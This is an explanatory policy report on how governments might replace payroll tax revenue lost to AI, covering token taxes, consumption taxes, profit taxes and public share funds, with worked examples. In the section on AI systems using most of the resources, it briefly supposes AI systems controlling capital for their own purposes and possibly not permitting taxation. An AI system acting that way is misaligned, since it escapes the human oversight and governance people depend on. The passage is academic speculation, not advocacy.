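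The House referred the bill to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). It has three Democratic cosponsors, and the House has not voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats have since won control of both chambers, as Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* notes, so Casar could reintroduce it with better prospects. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can often pass tax measures with a simple majority in the Senate, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

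### Other American proposals

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token bills, with the money set aside for displaced workers. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists both ideas, along with a token tax that Mallory McMorrow proposed while running for the Senate in Michigan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he called this a "reasonable solution" although it was against his own economic interest.

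Other lawmakers want to tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposes taxing their operators' gross receipts and ending several of their tax breaks, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity use is easier to measure because utilities already record it for each customer. But data centre taxes apply where the computing happens, so a company could avoid them by running its models in another country and still selling to American customers.

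OpenAI's 2026 policy paper warns that AI will reduce payroll tax revenue. It calls for taxes "related to automated labor", higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, and incentives for firms that keep and retrain workers. But it gives no rates or method of collection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Some of these taxes would fall on OpenAI itself, so the missing details would affect how much it pays.

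### The case for taxing tokens

In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, Casar argues that revenue from a token tax would grow with AI use and would arrive even if employers laid people off before AI companies made a profit. That timing is an advantage over the corporate tax, because a young company that spends heavily on computing can grow for years without owing tax on profits, while a token tax would raise money from its first sale.

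A token tax could also reduce the tax advantage that machines have over workers. An employer can deduct both wages and AI bills from its taxable profit, but it owes payroll tax only on the wages. On average, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Wossnig. Bill Gates, who wants a tax on tokens and robots, says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

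Countries without AI companies of their own could collect the tax too. Irwin and colleagues would charge it where the customer is, so Argentina could tax tokens that people there buy from an American company, even if the computers are in Texas.

### Replacing the payroll tax on one job

Suppose AI takes over the whole of a job that pays $60,000 a year. The government loses $9,180 a year in payroll tax, counting both the worker's and the employer's halves. If the AI uses a billion tokens a year, about 4 million per working day, at $5 per million, the employer spends $5,000 on tokens. Recovering the lost payroll tax would require a tax of $9.18 per million tokens, about 184 percent of their price.

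AI also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. The table shows what would happen if token prices fell that fast and the employer kept using a billion tokens.

| | At $5 per million tokens | A year later, at 38 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tokens | $5,000 | $385 |
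| Revenue from a 3% tax, the Casar bill's starting rate | $150 | $12 |
| Revenue from a 10% tax, as Weinberg proposes | $500 | $38 |
| Revenue from a 184% tax | $9,180 | $706 |
| Revenue from a tax of $9.18 per million tokens | $9,180 | $9,180 |

The taxes on spending lose 92 percent of their revenue in a year. To collect $9,180 again, the government would have to raise the 184 percent rate to about 2,400 percent. The tax per token raises as much as before, but it is now 24 times the price of the tokens. Someone who bought a million tokens for a private project would pay $9.56 instead of 38 cents. If the price fell thirteenfold again the next year, the tax would be about 310 times the price.

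Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's idea, makes the same objection. As Wossnig summarises it, a fixed tax per token soon becomes confiscatory, or worthless if the government keeps lowering it to match prices. Friedman thinks token prices have been falling even faster, by roughly two hundredfold a year.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, Epoch AI measures the cost of a result, so part of the fall may come from models that need fewer tokens rather than from cheaper tokens. If the AI did the job with 77 million tokens at the old price, the tax per token would also raise only $706. Second, customers may respond to lower prices by buying more. If they bought thirteen times as many tokens, the taxes on spending would raise as much as at first.

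The 184 percent rate also depends on how many tokens the job takes. If it took ten billion, the employer would spend $50,000 on them, and a tax of about 18 percent would raise as much as the payroll tax. AI would then be only a little cheaper than the worker, so fewer employers would switch.

At the Casar bill's starting rates, the tax on the AI in the example would be $150, less than 2 percent of the lost payroll tax. A grant for a new $60,000 job would have to cover $64,590, including the employer's payroll tax but not health insurance. AI would therefore have to replace about 430 workers for the tax to fund one new job. At a tax rate of 184 percent, the number would be seven.

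### Slowing layoffs or raising money

Casar wants the tax to slow job losses as well as to pay for new jobs. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

In the example, even the 184 percent tax would not save the job, because the employer pays $64,590 for the worker and would pay $14,180 for the AI, including the tax. The tax would have to be nearly 1,200 percent before the worker cost no more than the AI. If the employer then kept the worker, the government would collect no token tax but would still collect the payroll tax, so a prohibitive token tax could protect Social Security's income. However, the work would not be done the cheaper way.

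### Who counts the tokens

AI companies write their own tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, so the same sentence can count as twelve tokens with one company and fifteen with another. The count also varies between languages. Friedman objects that a provider could reduce its tax by changing the tokenizer, without changing what its customers get.

Irwin and colleagues don't mind if companies find more efficient ways to split text, because that would also save energy. They propose different rates for different families of models and for different languages. They are more worried about cheating. A provider could report the smallest of several valid counts for a text, claim that it used a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens that many models produce while working out an answer. Their proposed audit has three steps, each of which is used only if the previous one fails:

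1. The cloud company running the model checks the provider's count against its own records.
2. The tax authority charges a standard amount based on average use of that model, an idea borrowed from Norway.
3. Auditors get access to the model itself and check how it produced the text.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are still unsolved. For now, an audit would therefore require the third, which companies would resist because it exposes their trade secrets. This weakens Irwin and colleagues' claim that a token tax is easy to enforce.

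A tax on AI spending is much easier to check than a tax on tokens. Business customers keep their AI bills because they deduct the cost from taxable profits, so the tax authority could compare those bills with the provider's return. If a provider undercounted tokens but charged the same total, it would owe the same tax.

Deciding which spending counts is harder. Many companies sell AI as one feature of a larger product, such as an office software subscription, so somebody has to decide how much of the price is for AI. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with taxing electricity. They ask whether the power used for an ordinary search engine counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. Under the Casar bill, officials would also have to put a market value on tokens that nobody paid for. The Tax Foundation suggests that designers of token taxes learn from the "bit tax", an idea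 from the early internet for taxing data by volume, regardless of its value.

### Foreign providers and private machines

If only American providers paid a token tax, customers could switch to foreign ones. Friedman calls such a tax a subsidy for foreign AI, and Palmer Luckey, a defence technology entrepreneur, makes the same point. Charging the tax where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose, would remove the foreign providers' advantage if they registered and paid. The United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American digital services in this way, so smaller countries might have to act together.

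Wossnig simulated an economy like Britain's, which pays foreign companies to use their AI. In the simulation, taxes on tokens or computing collect little of the foreign owners' profits, which leave the country as licence fees. Only a tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, can tax that money. The percentage charge on sales to local customers that Irwin and colleagues propose is close to the first of these. For a country like the United States, which owns much of the AI, Wossnig finds that the main problem is how the profits are shared at home.

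Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers are harder to tax because there is no sale to report. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international register, but present it as a topic for research. The Casar bill makes the company using the model responsible for the tax if its aim is to reduce workforce costs. An employer could claim that it used the model to do more work with the same staff, and the tax authority would have to prove otherwise.

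Employers have more reason to avoid the tax as its rate rises. Few would set up their own computers to avoid $150 a year, but avoiding $9,180 in tax for each of a hundred jobs would save $918,000 a year.

### AI use that replaces nobody

A token tax charges a hospital whose nurses use AI to write up notes at the same rate as a call centre that replaces its staff with AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation thinks AI has so far made employees more productive and hasn't replaced them. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) goes further and argues that growth from AI will require more workers.

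In principle, a tax on all AI spending could have a lower rate. If a tenth of the spending replaced workers at the prices in the example, a rate of about 18 percent on all of it would recover the lost payroll tax. But nine tenths of the revenue would come from users who had not replaced anyone. That could be acceptable if the tax were meant only to raise money, but not if it were meant to make companies pay for their own layoffs.

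The Casar bill links its tax rates to unemployment, so they would stay at their lowest if predictions of mass job losses were wrong. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax would then raise little. She is only partly right, because revenue also depends on how much AI companies sell, and they could sell a great deal to employers that kept all their workers.

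Linking the tax rate to unemployment is also imprecise. An ordinary recession would raise the rate even if AI had not caused it. U-4 also misses people who retire early and people who lose an office job and take a worse-paid one, although payroll tax revenue falls in both cases.

### Taxing a business input

Many economists object to taxing anything that companies use to produce something else. Their argument rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally buy and leave businesses free to choose the cheapest way of producing it.

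Suppose an insurer can process its claims with staff for $100,000 or with AI for $80,000. A 30 percent tax on AI would bring the cost of using AI to $104,000, so the insurer would use staff. The tax would raise no revenue, and processing the claims would use an extra $20,000 of resources that could have produced something else. If the government taxed insurance policies instead, the insurer would still use AI and the government would collect revenue.

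A tax on inputs can also build up along a chain of companies. If a software company pays the tax and raises its prices, its customers will pass the increase on to their own customers, and so on. The tax would fall most heavily on products that happened to go through the most companies using AI.

For these reasons, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would apply token taxes only to final users. A household's use of a chatbot would be taxed, but AI used in a factory or laboratory would be exempt. Korinek advises Anthropic without pay, and the exemption would suit AI companies, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis. Irwin and colleagues agree that business customers should be exempt.

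This is the main problem with using a token tax to replace payroll tax, because employers that replace workers with AI are business customers. With the exemption, the government would recover none of the $9,180 from the employer in the earlier example. Removing the exemption would make the tax change how companies produce things, which Diamond and Mirrlees warn against. Irwin and colleagues want token taxes to make up for the taxes that workers no longer pay, but their exemption would leave out most of the AI that replaces workers. The Casar bill does tax business use.

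Supporters can reply that payroll tax already favors AI over workers. Suppose AI costs $62,000 a year for a job that a worker would do for $60,000. Without taxes the employer would keep the worker, but the employer's half of the payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $64,590, so the employer buys the AI. A 5 percent tax on the AI would reverse that decision. This argument is sound, but it only matters when the costs are close. If the AI cost $5,000, the employer would choose it with or without payroll tax. Lowering the payroll tax and replacing the lost revenue with a broader tax would also remove the bias, without raising the cost of AI for everyone else.

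### When economic models support a tax on AI

Diamond and Mirrlees assume that a government has good ways to tax final purchases and to help people who lose out. Several recent models leave out such assumptions or include costs that companies ignore, and some of them support taxing AI even when businesses use it.

Falk and Tsoukalas, whose work Faivre and Cen summarise, focus on the spending lost when workers are laid off. A company that lays people off keeps all the savings, but the workers' lower spending hurts many other companies too, so each company has a reason to automate more than is good for business as a whole. A tax equal to the harm to other companies would correct this, but it would fall on layoffs caused by automation, which are harder to measure than tokens.

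In a 2025 paper, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find a case for taxing technology that replaces workers when helping those workers afterwards is costly. The tax would encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more useful. Korinek and Lockwood explain that this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value, because little work is left for the tools to improve. The case for the tax is therefore strongest early on, while most people still have jobs.

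Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, come close to the opposite conclusion about timing. In their model of office workers and manual workers, the government wants to move income from the better-paid group to the worse-paid group. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so if its support is too generous, some better-paid people will work less to qualify. The wider the pay gap, the less they need to work to match the other group's earnings.

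While office work pays more than manual work, AI narrows the gap because it mainly competes with office workers, so the model supports subsidising AI. Once office pay has fallen so far that office workers consider manual jobs, more AI makes the problem worse, and the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise manual work. This holds even if everyone receives a basic income. Growiec and colleagues think AI could soon reach that point, but the model shows only whether to tax AI, not at what rate. The tax also falls on AI as capital, such as the computers and software a company owns, so the model is not a direct argument for taxing tokens.

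Korinek and Lockwood also consider a distant future in which AI systems own all the capital, run the economy and use part of the output for their own purposes. People would earn no wages, and a tax on what they buy would miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI's capital. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent. If AI capital worth 100 grew to 120 in a year, people would receive 4.8 and the AI would reinvest the rest. When they assume that people are less willing to wait for a richer future, the best rate is about 11 percent, and people would receive nearly 13.

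## Taxing consumption and profits, or owning shares

A token tax that exempts businesses would miss most of the AI that replaces workers, and one that includes them would discourage companies from producing things the cheapest way. Governments could instead tax what people buy, tax the profits that AI brings in, or own shares in the companies that earn them. Each could raise large sums, but the money would not automatically go to the services that had lost revenue.

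### The case for taxing spending

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue in this stage. In the second, AI systems use much of the output for their own purposes.

Taxes on wages and on spending have similar effects today, because most people live on what they earn. High rates of either discourage work, which limits how much a government can raise. For a wage tax, the limit gets lower as the labour share falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most it can raise is:

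maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how much people cut back on work when the tax rises. The table uses ε = 0.5 as an illustration.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP. On these assumptions, a wage tax could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, half its present level. Total wages in dollars could still grow if AI made the economy grow fast enough.

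A consumption tax also raises money from people who have no wages. A 25 percent tax on spending and a 20 percent tax on wages both leave a worker who earns $100,000 with $80,000 worth of goods. Someone who lives on $100,000 of savings avoids the wage tax but pays the spending tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-off tax on existing wealth.

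They prefer this to taxing investment income, which penalises people for waiting to spend. If $100,000 grows at 5 percent a year, it becomes about $432,000 after 30 years. A 20 percent tax on each year's return lowers growth to 4 percent, and the saver ends up with about $324,000, a quarter less. Someone who spends the $100,000 at once pays none of this tax. A consumption tax takes the same share from both, so it gives nobody a reason to save less.

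The one-off tax on wealth is efficient because people can't undo saving they have already done. It would also annoy pensioners who had saved out of taxed wages, because they would pay tax again when they spent the savings. French pensioners protested in 2018 over a much smaller loss.

### How high the tax would have to be

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all federal, state and local taxes in the United States. Replacing only the payroll taxes for Social Security's pension and disability funds would take a much lower rate. Those taxes raised $1.32 trillion in 2025, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). American consumption is about two thirds of GDP, or roughly $20 trillion, so a 6.6 percent tax on all of it would raise the same amount. If Congress exempted half of all spending, such as rent, food and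 medical care, the rate would be about 13 percent.

The tax would also make pensions more expensive, because pensions already in payment rise with consumer prices. Social Security paid $1.597 trillion in benefits in 2025, according to 401(k) Specialist's *2026 Social Security Trustees Report Moves Insolvency to 2032*. If the tax raised prices by 6.6 percent, benefits would go up by about $105 billion a year, and the tax rate would have to rise to about 7.1 percent to cover the increase.

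The United States has no national sales tax or value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Most other rich countries have a VAT. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on their paper, the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but doubts the change would be a shock. The American income tax already resembles a consumption tax for most households, because people can deduct many kinds of saving. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, told Bloomberg Government that he doesn't expect AI to displace workers too quickly for governments to handle, and sees no reason why taxes on income and consumption would stop working.

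The revenue would go to the federal government's general budget unless Congress reserved it for Social Security and Medicare, as France did with its tax on nearly all income. Dynan and colleagues warn that paying for these programmes from general revenue on a large scale would weaken the idea that people have earned their benefits by working. A transit agency would get nothing from a federal tax without a separate grant, though its state could raise its own sales tax and reserve the money for transit.

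### If people without wages spend less

People who lose their wages also spend less, so a consumption tax might lose revenue along with the payroll tax. Price and Suresh point out that most households depend on labour income to pay for what they consume. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports a broader objection from Bogenschneider, a tax scholar at Texas A&M University, that only humans pay sales tax, VAT and property tax. This overstates the problem a little, because companies pay property tax on their offices and data centres.

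The objection would be right if the lost wages disappeared, but somebody else receives the money, and the revenue depends on who that is:

- Shareholders who spend the money pay the consumption tax on it.
- Shareholders who save the money pay the tax only when they or their heirs spend it.
- Foreign shareholders mostly spend the money abroad and pay tax there.
- Companies that spend the money on more computers pay nothing, because a consumption tax exempts business purchases.
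- Customers who pay lower prices have money left over for other things. If people make those things, the money becomes wages again.

In the next table, total income stays at 100, workers spend 90 percent of what they receive, and owners of capital spend 40 percent. These spending rates are assumptions, though people with high incomes generally save more.

| Labour share | Base of a wage tax | Base of a consumption tax |
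|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 |
| 30% | 30 | 55 |
| 0% | 0 | 40 |

When the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the wage tax base shrinks by 17 percent and the consumption tax base by 7 percent. The objection is therefore partly right, but a consumption tax holds up much better than a payroll tax, and economic growth could more than make up for the 7 percent loss.

Timing is a harder problem. The Treasury can borrow while it waits thirty years for shareholders to pay a tax, but a pay-as-you-go pension fund needs money now to pay current pensions.

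The objection is stronger when the government gives people the money they spend. Korinek and Lockwood would use the revenue for an equal payment to everybody, so people who spend little would receive more than they pay in tax. With a 10 percent consumption tax, the government would get back about $91 of every $1,000 it paid out, so that part of the revenue would be its own money. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, which would require a consumption tax of about 25 percent before any of the revenue went to existing services.

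Weinzierl suspects that a large basic income would not help people cope well with losing their careers, and suggests using the revenue to subsidise work. The subsidies could support new jobs in fields such as space development, and tasks that pay little today but mean a lot to the people who do them.

### Different rates for different goods

Most economists now favour taxing nearly all consumption at a single rate. Multiple rates complicate the tax, and a government can usually help poorer people at less cost by taxing high earnings more. Korinek and Lockwood argue that this advice depends on people having earnings to tax, and that the case for a single rate would be weaker in an economy with little paid work.

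Higher consumption taxes would also give people more reason to avoid them. The economic damage from this avoidance rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 37.5 percent tax would do about 14 times as much damage as a 10 percent tax. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a tax on goods that makes dishwashers more expensive but doesn't apply to the time people spend washing dishes by hand, so some people will wash by hand only because of the tax. A government can't tax their time, but it could tax the brushes and washing-up liquid they use at a higher rate.

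The same approach could recover some of the revenue lost to tax evasion. If many builders take cash and don't report it, the government could raise the tax on paint and timber, but people who paint their own homes would pay the higher tax too.

Weinzierl isn't convinced that such refinements would be worthwhile, since a very productive economy might need only fairly low tax rates. This seems right for the early years. A single rate of the 7 percent or so needed to replace Social Security's payroll tax would do little harm.

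### If AI systems use most of the resources

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the consumption tax also raises too little revenue. They suggest this could happen if a few people owned the AI industry, had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their profits. It could also happen if AI systems themselves decided how to use resources and put most of them into more computers and power stations. If people consumed only 20 percent of what the economy produced, a 37.5 percent tax on their spending would raise 7.5 percent of output, less than a third of what American governments collect now.

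Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital at yearly rates of 4 to 11 percent, based on their model. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take this year can't grow for the next. The corporate income tax could provide the legal basis, but its purpose would have to change, because a tax on AI capital would have to reach the ordinary return on investment. Companies can now deduct depreciation and interest, which frees much of that return from tax.

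Weinzierl questions whether anyone could collect the tax. If people were still in charge, taxing capital would be easy to defend, because most countries already do it and the owners of AI would have gained enormously. If people were not in charge, it is unclear why the AI systems would allow the tax. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a government can still collect it, but their model does not explain why it could.

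### Raising the tax on profits

If AI turns wages into profits, a government can tax the profits more heavily. Price and Suresh think the 21 percent corporate rate would need to double. Doubling it would bring it close to the top rate on a high salary, which is 37 percent income tax plus 3.8 percent for Medicare's hospital fund.

Few salaries face such a high rate on every dollar. For the unmarried clerk and lawyer from the earlier comparison, the table shows the corporate rate that would raise as much federal revenue as their jobs did, if everything the employer had spent on them became profit.

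| | Clerk earning $60,000 | Lawyer earning $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax as a share of the employer's cost | 22% | 33% |
| Corporate rate needed if shareholders pay 9% tax on what is left | 14% | 27% |
| Corporate rate needed if shareholders pay no tax | 22% | 33% |
| Corporate rate needed if deductions also remove a third of the profit | 33% | 50% |

The present rate is more than enough to replace the tax lost on the clerk if shareholders pay their share, but in every case it is too low to replace the tax lost on the lawyer. Doubling the rate is a reasonable estimate of what is needed if AI mostly replaces well-paid people and companies can shrink their taxable profit. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that deductions and write-offs push the rate companies actually pay below the official one.

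Higher corporate taxes raise little when companies make little profit, as in RAND's scenarios where AI sells for about what it costs to run. This weakens one of Price and Suresh's own recommendations, to rely more on corporate and excise taxes. A consumption tax would raise more in these scenarios, because customers could spend their savings from lower prices on other things.

Even with healthy profits, the revenue from taxing them would go to the Treasury's general budget, and Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund would get none of it without a new law. Congress could follow Colombia, which reserved most of its replacement profit tax for the services that had lost payroll money.

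### Taxing investors as well as companies

Gordon and Patel argue that taxing capital income more effectively would help the federal budget more than any special tax on AI. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, GDP after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and all the extra income goes to capital owners. That income is about 26 percent of the larger GDP. Taxing it at the 25.9 percent that the richest fifth of households now pay, instead of 15 percent, would raise another 2.8 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Social Security's payroll tax raised about 4.4 percent of GDP in 2025. The gain would be smaller if the higher tax slowed growth or investors found ways around it.

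Most of the options are old. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), describes Senator Wyden's proposal to tax the richest Americans every year on increases in the value of their publicly traded shares, even if they don't sell them. Currently, if they hold the shares until they die, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain. Dynan and colleagues also mention a proposal to tax Californian billionaires 5 percent of their wealth over five years. By one estimate, these billionaires now pay only 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in income tax.

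Wamhoff and colleagues also want to change how companies deduct the cost of machines. A company that borrows $500,000 to buy a machine can deduct the full cost in the first year, but one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years has to spread the deduction over those years. Wamhoff and colleagues see this as a subsidy for replacing people. The comparison depends on the loan, because a company that paid cash for the machine would deduct the money when it spent it, as it does with wages. The advantage comes from deducting both the whole price at once and the interest on the loan, which Korinek and Lockwood note can push the tax on such an investment below zero.

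### The risk of less investment

Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving, investment and growth. ITIF (2026) warns that such taxes could slow the spread of AI and notes that American semiconductor companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. That figure is weak evidence for the warning, because a profit tax doesn't directly reduce revenue. ITIF also cites a study by Mulligan and colleagues, which found that lower corporate taxes can make research in the United States more productive.

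Korinek and Lockwood would limit the damage by taxing rents, which are profits above what investors need to go ahead with a project. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and investors want at least $8 million a year from it. If it earns exactly $8 million, a 42 percent tax leaves $4.6 million and they won't build it. If it earns $30 million, the tax leaves $17.4 million and they will still build it. A 42 percent tax on only the profit above $8 million would take nothing in the first case and raise $9.2 million a year in the second.

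Tax officials would have trouble telling a rent from a reward for taking risks. A company may lose money on nine AI products and make a fortune on the tenth, and its investors would not have funded any of them without the hope of that fortune. A fair tax on rents would therefore have to refund part of the losses, which governments are reluctant to do. Some rents, such as those from land, radio frequencies and satellite orbits, are easier to identify because nobody can produce more of these resources. Gordon and Patel write that substantial revenue from a tax on AI windfalls may be years away.

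### Profits that move abroad

Raising the corporate tax rate also increases what companies save by moving profits abroad. Price and Suresh single out companies that transfer patents and software to foreign subsidiaries, and Wamhoff and colleagues think AI companies will copy the technology companies that have done this.

Suppose a company earns $100 in the United States and pays its foreign subsidiary an $80 licence fee to use software. If the company pays a total of 10 percent tax on profits it reports abroad, the fee saves it $8.80 at the present American rate of 21 percent and $25.60 if that rate doubles. Several bills in Congress would make companies pay more American tax on foreign profits that other governments tax lightly. Without such a rule, doubling the rate would raise far less than double the revenue.

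A consumption tax avoids this problem because it depends on where the customer lives, and customers are much harder to move than patents.

### Owning part of the companies

The corporate tax already gives the government a share of corporate profits. The government could take a more direct share by owning stock and collecting dividends. Several American states have sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds. Texas's fund paid nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year. Alaska's fund makes payments directly to residents, which fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

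Korinek and Lockwood like public ownership partly because it works as insurance. The shares should become valuable if AI replaces most workers and payroll tax revenue collapses. If AI disappoints, the shares return little, but the government still has its payroll taxes. Dynan and colleagues add that a later Congress would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying the government, because most tax avoidance is meant to leave more money for shareholders, and the government would be one of them.

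The government could buy shares with borrowed money or tax revenue, or require companies to pay a tax in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, proposed that companies developing generative AI pay a one-time tax in shares. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026, would apply the idea on a far larger scale. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government and pay no cash, and an investor who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

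The fund would start with about $7 trillion in shares, according to Wamhoff and colleagues. It could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. The bill allows Congress to spend the money on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. The list doesn't include Social Security or the transit agencies, courts and training funds that could lose revenue because of AI.

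The bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would presumably have to come from dividends. Because the government would own half of each company and receive the same dividend per share as everyone else, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to pay the fund $350 billion. Many growing companies pay no dividends. The fund's seven commissioners would also vote its shares to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, even if that reduced profits. That may be good policy, but it would make the fund a less dependable source of money for pensions.

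The plan would also be legally novel. Wamhoff and colleagues note that Congress has never used a tax to become a company's part-owner. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, but shells carry no voting rights. Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considered it unlikely to pass under Republican control. Like the Casar bill, it would have better prospects in the next Congress but could still face a veto.

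### How large a fund would have to be

The size of a fund that could replace a tax follows from one division:

size of fund = yearly revenue to replace ÷ share of the fund paid out each year

The next table applies it to the $1.32 trillion that Social Security collected in payroll taxes in 2025. The last column compares the result with the $2.56 trillion the pension and disability funds held in reserve at the end of that year.

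| Yearly payout | Fund needed | Compared with present reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the Sanders bill | $26.4 trillion | 10 times |
| 4% | $33 trillion | 13 times |
| 3% | $44 trillion | 17 times |
| 2.6%, roughly what the reserves earned in 2025 | $51 trillion | 20 times |

At a 5 percent payout, the fund would have to be nearly four times as large as the one Sanders proposes. A payout of 3 percent may be more realistic over the long run, because the payments have to keep up with wages. If shares returned 7 percent a year and total wages grew by 4 percent, the fund would have to reinvest 4 percent and could pay out only 3.

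Building such a fund from tax revenue would take decades. If the government invested $300 billion a year, about 1 percent of GDP, earned 5 percent on it and withdrew nothing, the fund would reach $26.4 trillion after about 35 years. Borrowing would be quicker but would leave much less to spend. If the shares earned 5 percent and the government paid 4 percent interest on its debt, a $26.4 trillion fund would bring in only $264 billion a year after interest.

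A fund looks more practical if it has to replace only part of the revenue. If AI reduced taxable wages by a tenth, Social Security would lose $132 billion a year, which a $2.6 trillion fund paying out 5 percent could replace. The Sanders fund could cover a loss of about a quarter, if Congress gave Social Security the whole payout and share prices didn't fall. Social Security now keeps its reserves in government bonds, so Congress would have to change the law to let it share in the fund's returns.

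### Shares in individual accounts

Governments could also give the shares to citizens, which supporters call universal basic capital. Dynan and colleagues describe two versions. In one, everyone has a claim on a public fund but can't sell it, and the government turns the claim into a regular income when they reach a certain age. In the other, young adults receive ordinary shares in a fund that tracks the whole stock market and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling early. OpenAI has proposed its own version, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

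At a 5 percent payout, an account would need $20,000 to provide $1,000 a year. To match the average Social Security retirement benefit, which is above $22,500 a year, each retired person would need an account of at least $450,000.

The money from shares in individual accounts would go to their owners, so transit agencies and courts would receive some of it only through taxes on what the owners spent. The accounts could reduce the need for public pensions if people kept their shares until they retired, but someone who sold them at 25 and lost the money would need the same pension as before.

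## What happens when an earmarked tax runs short

Most of the replacement taxes exist only as proposals, so a service could lose its old tax years before it gets a new one. The Universal Service Fund, an American programme that spends about $8 billion a year on phone and internet connections, has had this problem for two decades. A charge on phone calls funds it, but people have moved, for reasons unrelated to AI, to internet services that the charge doesn't cover.

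### A charge on phone calls

In 2025 the Universal Service Fund authorised $4.55 billion for networks in rural and other areas that are expensive to serve, $2.38 billion for schools and libraries, $924 million for discounts to low-income households and $601 million for rural health care, according to *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. Phone companies must pay the fund a percentage of what they earn from interstate and international calls, and they can pass the cost on to their customers.

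The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, resets the percentage every quarter to match the programmes' expected cost:

rate = cost ÷ (0.99 × (revenue − cost))

The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the figures for July to September:

1. The programmes needed $2.003 billion.
2. Phone companies expected $7.222 billion from interstate and international calls. This included the charge itself, which customers pay as part of their bills, so the FCC subtracted $2.003 billion.
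3. The FCC took off another 1 percent for contributions it would never collect, which left a base of $5.167 billion.
4. Dividing $2.003 billion by $5.167 billion gives 38.77 percent, which the FCC rounded up to 38.8.

A customer with $20 of interstate charges on a bill could pay up to $7.76 for the fund. The rate takes effect without a vote if the FCC's commissioners do nothing for 14 days after their staff publish it.

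### From under 6 percent to 48

The rate was below 6 percent in 2000 and stayed under 20 percent until the end of 2018, according to Broadband Breakfast. The later figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service and the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), the non-profit that runs the fund for the FCC.

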